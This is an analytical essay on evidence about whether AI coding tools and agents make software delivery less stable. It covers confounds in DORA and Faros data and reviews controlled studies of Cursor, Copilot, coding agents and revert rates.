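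Layoffs also distort measures per developer. Suppose a team of 20 has 60 bugs in a quarter, or 3 per developer. If five people leave and the number of bugs stays the same, the figure rises 33%, to 4 per developer. Faros reports a 54% rise in bugs per developer, and if its customers' teams shrank, that could explain part of the rise. If the teams grew, the figure would understate the rise in total bugs. Faros advises against cutting staff on the basis of AI's output, because quality problems could force a company to rehire within months.

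New products often suit AI tools because there is less old code to fit in with. They may also fail more often because their tests are sparse and their requirements keep changing, which could make AI look more harmful than it is. DORA's question about the software's age should remove part of this bias, but age is a rough guide. If a twelve-year-old online shop adds a marketplace for other sellers, the marketplace still counts as old software in the survey. Old systems could also make AI look less harmful than it is, if they fail often and their developers use little AI.

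Better incident reporting can make failures appear to increase when they don't. Suppose the online shop has ten failures a month and its staff record six. The company then buys AI coding tools, along with software that opens a ticket whenever the checkout page returns errors. If the company now records nine of the ten failures, its incident count rises by 50%. Better reporting affects telemetry most, but it can also change survey answers, because people can only report failures they know about.

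When teams adopt AI after an unusually bad period, a comparison over time can make AI look less harmful. Suppose a team usually has 10 incidents a month, has 18 a month in one bad quarter, and then adopts AI. Incidents would probably fall back towards 10 with or without AI. If the bad quarter is one of the team's two quarters with the lowest AI use, the comparison makes the drop look like an effect of AI. Telemetry could help identify such cases because it shows when incidents rose and when AI use began to grow, but Faros's headline figures only compare the quarters of lowest and highest use.

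One confound is specific to the 2025 survey, whose adoption score combines trust in AI with reliance on it and reflexive use. If smooth releases lead people to trust AI more, people with stable delivery will tend to score higher, which would hide some of the instability that goes with heavy use.

DORA describes a feedback loop in which trust encourages use and use builds trust. It treats the three answers as one factor partly because the survey covers a single point in time, and notes that data from the same people over time would have let it model the loop explicitly. A cheerful respondent may also report both high trust and few failures. The survey found an association with instability despite these biases, which slightly strengthens the finding.

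Trust could also cause failures if people who trust the code stop reading it. That would be a real effect, but it would come from how people use the tool, so a team could avoid it by reviewing code as carefully as before.

### What Faros's comparison over time includes

Faros standardised its metrics within each company, so a bank that records every minor fault doesn't distort the figures for a company that records only outages. It also compared each team with itself. These steps remove lasting differences between companies and teams, which is an advantage over a one-time survey, but they don't remove changes over time.

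In Faros's data, the share of developers with a licence for an AI tool stayed flat, but the share who used one each week was 60%, compared with 40% in the earlier dataset. Faros attributes this to companies spending the past year encouraging developers to use the tools they already had. A company running such a campaign may also be reorganising its teams or setting more ambitious targets, in which case its AI use would be highest in the same quarters as those other changes.

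The correlation test doesn't solve this problem, because two quantities that both rise every quarter have a rank correlation of exactly 1 even if they are unrelated. If a team's AI use and its number of customers both grow every quarter for eight quarters, AI use will correlate perfectly with any problems that increase with customer numbers. A statistically significant correlation means that chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that AI is the cause.

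Teams that used little AI throughout could show how much incidents rose without it. Faros instead focused on teams as the share of their developers using AI each week rose above half. About 20% of the teams in its dataset had not crossed that threshold and might have served as a comparison group, though a poor one if many of them maintained old systems.

The dataset also includes only companies that chose to buy Faros's software. Some may have bought it because their delivery was already getting worse, and others because they were growing quickly. In either case, incidents might have increased even without AI.

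Only about 10% of the dataset included deployment data. In that subset, the time from commit to production rose by 480.4%, but teams varied so much that Faros recommends relying only on the direction of the result.

Small baselines can inflate a rise or make one appear where none exists. If one team goes from one incident a month to four and another goes from four to one, their combined total stays at five, but the average of their percentage changes (up 300% and down 75%) is a rise of 112.5%. If Faros averaged its teams' percentage changes this way, ordinary fluctuations in small counts could produce a large apparent increase.

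Faros also has a commercial interest in the result, because its software provides the visibility and control over engineering work that its report recommends. This may influence which numbers it emphasises, though it doesn't make them wrong. The executive summary includes the tripling of incidents per PR but leaves out the smaller rise in monthly incidents.

Google runs DORA and sells AI tools, so it has a commercial interest in favorable findings about AI. Commercial bias is therefore unlikely to explain why two DORA surveys linked AI adoption to less stable delivery.

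### Subtracting the shared trend

Suppose a group of teams adopts AI, and a similar group does not. Both start with an average of 10 incidents a month.

| Teams | Incidents a month before | Incidents a month after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| Non-adopters | 10 | 14 | 4 |

After adopting AI, the adopters went from 10 incidents a month to 16, a rise of 60%. But the non-adopters also had 4 more a month. If the adopters would have had the same increase without AI, only 2 of their 6 additional incidents could be due to AI, a rise of about 14% over the 14 they would have had anyway. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

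The method works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without AI. If the adopters were also launching a new product and would have had 17 incidents a month without AI, then AI prevented one incident a month instead of causing two. AI may also affect the non-adopters. If their incidents rose partly because they depend on software that other teams wrote with AI, subtracting their trend leaves out some of the harm AI caused.

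Faros reports a 57.9% rise in monthly incidents but has no comparison group of non-adopters, as better-controlled studies do. If incidents would have risen by 20% anyway, a further rise of about 32% would be left to attribute to AI (1.579 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.32). If they would have risen by 40%, about 13% would be left, and if they would have risen by 60%, nothing would. Faros's figures aren't enough to tell which of these is right.

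### Agreement between sources with the same biases

DORA, Faros and several vendors' surveys all report more failures or less stability with AI. This agreement is strong evidence if the sources' errors have separate causes, because the same error is then unlikely to appear in all of them. But a shared confound could bias every result in the same direction.

Repeated findings are weaker evidence when the studies share a confound. Suppose a study has a 90% chance of finding more failures if AI causes them, and a 30% chance of finding more because of a confound if AI doesn't. A reader who starts out undecided should be 75% confident that AI causes failures after one such finding. A second study with the same result and independent errors should raise that to 90%. But if the same confound affects both studies so strongly that they always agree, the second adds nothing, and the reader should remain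 75% confident even after ten more studies of the same kind.

Respondents to DORA's survey may misremember, while duplicate tickets may inflate Faros's incident counts. Because these errors have different causes, the agreement between the two sources makes simple measurement error a less likely explanation. It does much less to rule out deadline pressure, layoffs, new products or better incident reporting, which could make AI look more harmful in both.

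Faros argues that telemetry is more reliable than DORA's surveys because perception lags behind reality. This criticism is fair for questions about how productive people feel. It is weaker for DORA's questions about failed deployments and unplanned repairs, and telemetry also depends on human judgement.

The vendors' surveys add less evidence because they rely on self-reports, as DORA does, and the vendors often sell a remedy for the problems they find. Another such survey would add little. Records showing that failures rose only after AI use increased would be stronger evidence, especially if failures did not rise on similar teams without AI.

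## What studies with a comparison group found

AI adoption could make delivery less stable by raising change volume, if the extra volume lowers code quality and the poorer code causes more production failures. Studies that compare changes among adopters with changes among non-adopters have mostly tested whether AI raises volume, and they generally find that it does. Several also find more warnings and complexity in the code. Very few track how the code performs in production, and no published trial seems to have assigned AI tools at random and then measured change fail rate.

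### How the Cursor study built its control group

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that did not. The researchers could not see who used Cursor, so they searched for the settings files that configure it for a project. They used the date such a file was first committed as the project's adoption date.

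Projects that adopt a new tool may already be growing faster than others. To allow for this, the researchers estimated each project's probability of adopting Cursor in a given month from its age, its activity in each of the previous six months and its earlier history. They matched each adopter with three non-adopters with a similar probability and the same main programming language. Monthly activity matters because two projects with 20 PRs in July are poor matches if one had 5 in June and the other 40.

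The researchers then used only the months without Cursor, from both groups, to estimate each project's usual level and the trend that all projects shared. From these they predicted what each adopter would have done without Cursor, and they estimated the effect as the gap between that prediction and what happened. Before adoption, the two groups did not diverge significantly on any outcome, which makes the prediction more believable.

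### A short gain in speed and a lasting rise in complexity

The table shows the average effects after adoption. The intervals follow from the study's standard errors.

| Monthly outcome | Average change | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | −6% to +12% |
| Lines added | +28.6% | +4% to +58% |
| Code warnings | +30.3% | +18% to +44% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | −2% to +17% |
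| Code complexity | +41.6% | +27% to +57% |

The gain in speed lasted two months. Commits rose by 55.4% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, and lines added rose three- to fivefold in the first month. Warnings and complexity stayed higher after the speed gain ended.

Cursor may not have caused all of the first month's increase. A developer might set it up because they are about to start a large piece of work, and the matching can't account for this because it uses only data from earlier months.

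Both quality measures come from SonarQube, a program that inspects code without running it. Its warnings flag possible reliability, security and maintenance problems, though some are false alarms. Its complexity score estimates how hard the logic is to follow. Both are project-wide totals, so they tend to rise as a project grows. When He and colleagues held project size and several other factors constant, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was about 9% higher. Most of the additional warnings therefore seem to come from more code rather than worse code per line.

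This is evidence that AI raises change volume, at least briefly, and that more code brings more potential problems. The study did not record deployments or incidents, so it can't show whether delivery stability changed. Half of the adopting projects had three contributors or fewer, and many may have no production system.

He and colleagues also found that complexity slows later work. They estimate that complexity would have to increase roughly threefold to cancel Cursor's speed gain, but it rose only 42%. They think many developers also became frustrated with Cursor and used it less. Output stayed higher in months when developers were still editing the Cursor settings, but those may simply have been busy months.

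### Coding agents in open-source projects

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied nearly the same method to agents that write whole PRs, such as Codex, Devin and Claude Code. Most projects in the study adopted these agents in mid-2025.

The effect on volume depended on whether a project had used an AI code editor before. In 401 projects with no sign of earlier use, compared with 606 controls, commits rose by 36% (95% interval about 23% to 51%) and lines added by 77% (44% to 116%). In 117 projects that had already used one, compared with 73 controls, neither changed significantly. Complexity rose by 35% in the first group and 43% in the second. Warnings rose by 18% in the first group and 19% in the second, but the second group was smaller and its increase in warnings could be due to chance.

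The selection of projects probably overstates the agents' effect on volume. Agarwal and colleagues kept only adopters with at least ten agent-written PRs, which leaves out projects that tried an agent briefly and stopped. The complexity result also has a problem. In the projects that already used an AI editor, complexity two months before the first agent PR was significantly higher than predicted, and the agent can't have caused that. The researchers acknowledge such early differences as a limitation.

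How a team sets up its agents may matter too. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) grades the maturity of projects' AI practices by the AI configuration files kept with their code. After agents arrived, code quality declined 1.7 to 2.0 times as much in the least mature projects as in the others, and the decline showed little sign of reversing. Changes in speed were similar across the groups. Even the most mature group, which had only 40 projects, had a 31.4% rise in duplicated code. The configuration files were not randomly assigned, so they may only be a sign of a careful team.

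### Randomised trials of earlier tools

Random assignment removes the concern that adopters already differed from other developers. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, analyses the largest such trials, which took place at Microsoft, Accenture and an anonymous Fortune 100 company. Each company gave a random subset of its developers early access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested completions as they typed. Microsoft's rollout was in 2022 and the other two were in 2023, according to the US Congressional Research Service briefing *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work*.

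Across the three trials, which included 4,867 developers, the researchers estimated that using Copilot increased the number of tasks developers completed by 26.08%, with a standard error of 10.3 points and a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%. Having access had a smaller effect because many developers who had it did not use the tool. MIT Sloan reports that less experienced developers gained more, and that the companies designed and ran the trials while the researchers analysed the data. The trials are strong evidence that one early tool raised change volume, though the results varied between companies. They did not measure production failures.

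In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomised tasks instead of people, allowing AI on some of 246 tasks and not on others. The 16 experienced developers worked in mature projects they had known for five years on average, and mostly used Cursor when AI was allowed. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39% longer. The trial measured time per task, so it doesn't show whether developers would submit more changes over a month or whether those changes would fail.

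METR, which ran the trial, began a larger one with newer tools in August 2025. It considers the new data unreliable because more developers declined to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI (METR, 2026). Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The true saving could be larger, since developers who gain most from AI have the most reason to decline.

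### Merged PRs at Microsoft in 2026

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tools much closer to current ones. In early 2026, Microsoft engineers began using Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that developers operate through typed commands. The researchers followed engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January and compared them with engineers who never used either.

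They divided the non-users at random into ten groups and calculated each group's average number of merged PRs per day. They then fitted a statistical model to 461 days of data from before the rollout to predict the future adopters' output from these ten averages. They used the model to estimate how many PRs the adopters would have merged over the next 115 days without the agents. The adopters merged 24.0% more than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

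Unlike the speed gain in the Cursor study, this gain lasted. It was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers repeated the analysis with a false start date in October 2025 and, as expected, found no clear change (−1.1%, interval −10.6% to 8.6%). Engineers had already had Copilot in their code editors for years, so the 24% gain is in addition to any effect of earlier AI tools.

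The comparison can't account for events that affected only the adopters, such as a product launch. A second analysis compared each engineer's own weeks and found that engineers merged 50.1% more PRs in weeks with five or more days of agent use than in weeks with none. Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat this as an association because engineers may have had easier tasks in the heavy-use weeks. They did not measure code quality or production failures, and they describe quality as the pressing open question.

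In their GitHub study, Demirer and colleagues found far larger gains in lines of code than in releases. They drew their comparison group from a year earlier so that few of its members would be using AI privately. This method can't separate the effect of AI from other changes that affected all developers only in the later year, although tests with non-AI tools gave the researchers some reassurance. Commits rose by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% once developers added agents that work alongside them, and 180% with agents that work alone. The researchers could judge quality only indirectly, from downloads and ratings of new apps.

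### Bug rates and reverted changes

A few comparisons come closer to measuring delivery stability. In 2024, the engineering analytics company Uplevel compared 351 developers who had access to Copilot with 434 who did not. Its report, *Can Generative AI Improve Developer Productivity?*, gives a 41% higher bug rate for those with access and no change in the number of pull requests. The two groups had similar roles, working days and pull request counts. The data cover the same three months in 2023, before Copilot arrived, and in 2024, after it did.

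The 41% is a relative increase, so if 5% of PRs had bugs before, about 7% would have them afterwards. Uplevel doesn't report the starting rate or a confidence interval, and it measured access to Copilot, not use. It describes the results as observational and "not causal". If the effect is real, it isn't due to a larger number of changes, because the number of PRs stayed the same. The comparison is therefore about AI's direct effect on code quality. It also doesn't measure delivery stability directly, since a bug in a PR doesn't necessarily lead to a failed deployment.

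A study by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago is the closest thing to a controlled test of production failures. It covers the period after Cursor made its agent the default way to generate code. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* gives the sample as 24 organisations that already had Cursor and 8 that did not. The organisations with Cursor merged 39% more PRs each week relative to those without it, with no significant change in the share reverted over the following six months. *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025), a summary on Cursor's own website, adds that the rate of bug fixes fell slightly and that the average PR did not grow significantly.

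This is the best evidence that a company can merge many more changes without a higher share of them failing. But neither summary gives an interval for the revert rate, and with only eight control organisations, the study may well be too small to detect a rise from 3% to 4%. Even an unchanged rate would mean 39% more reverts in total. Reverts are also an imperfect measure of failed deployments, because developers can revert a change before it reaches production or repair a failed deployment with a hotfix instead of a revert.

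The result also bears on DORA's batch-size hypothesis. If PRs really did not grow, larger PRs can't have destabilised delivery at these companies. Each deployment could still have contained more changes, but neither summary reports how often the companies deployed.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 37,623 PRs from five agents with a matched set of human PRs, all dating from December 2024 to July 2025. Projects reverted 6.1% of the PRs from OpenAI's Codex, about half the human rate. Across all five agents, the code was also less likely than human code to contain signs of security problems, such as passwords written into it. The differences between agents were large, so Codex's low revert rate doesn't apply to the others.

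*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found negligible differences between agents and people in how often their PRs introduced bugs, and the agents' rate fell over time. It used a rough method to identify bug fixes, searching commit messages for words such as "fix" and "crash".

Both results weaken the claim that an individual agent-written change is riskier than a human-written one. But developers may give agents the easier tasks, and comparing PRs leaves out AI's effect on the rest of the team. If agents submit so many PRs that reviewers rush through human-written ones, more of the human PRs could fail, which would make the agents look better.

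### The missing test of production failures

These studies provide the least evidence on the last step, whether poorer code leads to more production failures. None measured code quality and then tracked whether the same code caused more rollbacks or incidents once deployed. SonarQube warnings are a weak substitute for that, because a project can have hundreds of them and never have an outage. Sarkar's study measured reverts, which are close to failures, but the flat revert rate it found could mean either that the code stayed as good or that review and testing caught more faults.

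A company with 200 teams could run a better test by drawing lots to decide which 100 get a new agent this quarter, then comparing change fail rate and failures per week. If each team makes 50 deployments and 4% normally fail, the trial has about a two-in-three chance of detecting a rise to 5%, or less if failures cluster in a few teams. A convincing test of stability therefore needs a large company or several quarters, while a 24% rise in merged PRs is much easier to detect.

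### From earlier tools to the agents of late 2026

Most of the controlled evidence concerns older tools. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found 14 suitable studies of developers' productivity, published between 2022 and 2025. Ten were randomised trials. Six of the 14 studied Copilot and two studied Cursor. Studies also measured different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes across the research it reviewed, while a typical study used five.

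AI probably raises the number of changes in other settings too, since the increase appeared in the Copilot trials of 2022 and 2023 and again at Microsoft in 2026, with different tools and methods. The size of the increase is harder to predict. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) draws the conclusion in its title from public PRs, using model upgrades in Claude Code and a suspension of the Fable 5 model as natural experiments. A team that switches to a stronger model may therefore not see its change volume rise in step with benchmark results.

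Whether the speed gain fades seems to depend on the setting. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that newer tools may explain why it lasted at Microsoft. They also point out that the Cursor study averaged over whole projects, so less keen users may have lowered the average gain as adoption spread. Open-source volunteers are also freer to drop a tool that annoys them than employees whose managers expect them to use it.

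The rise in complexity is less certain to carry over to companies that use the agents of late 2026. Companies often require review and testing that small open-source projects lack, which might stop needlessly complicated code before it merges. Agents can also run a program like SonarQube and fix its warnings before they submit a change. But an agent that writes far more code creates more chances for complexity to build up. No comparable study has measured complexity in such companies.

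Researchers will also struggle to find a control group for future studies, since few developers now work without AI and many refuse to. They can still compare ways of using AI. For example, a company could randomly choose which teams let agents merge low-risk changes without human review, then count the failed deployments in both groups.
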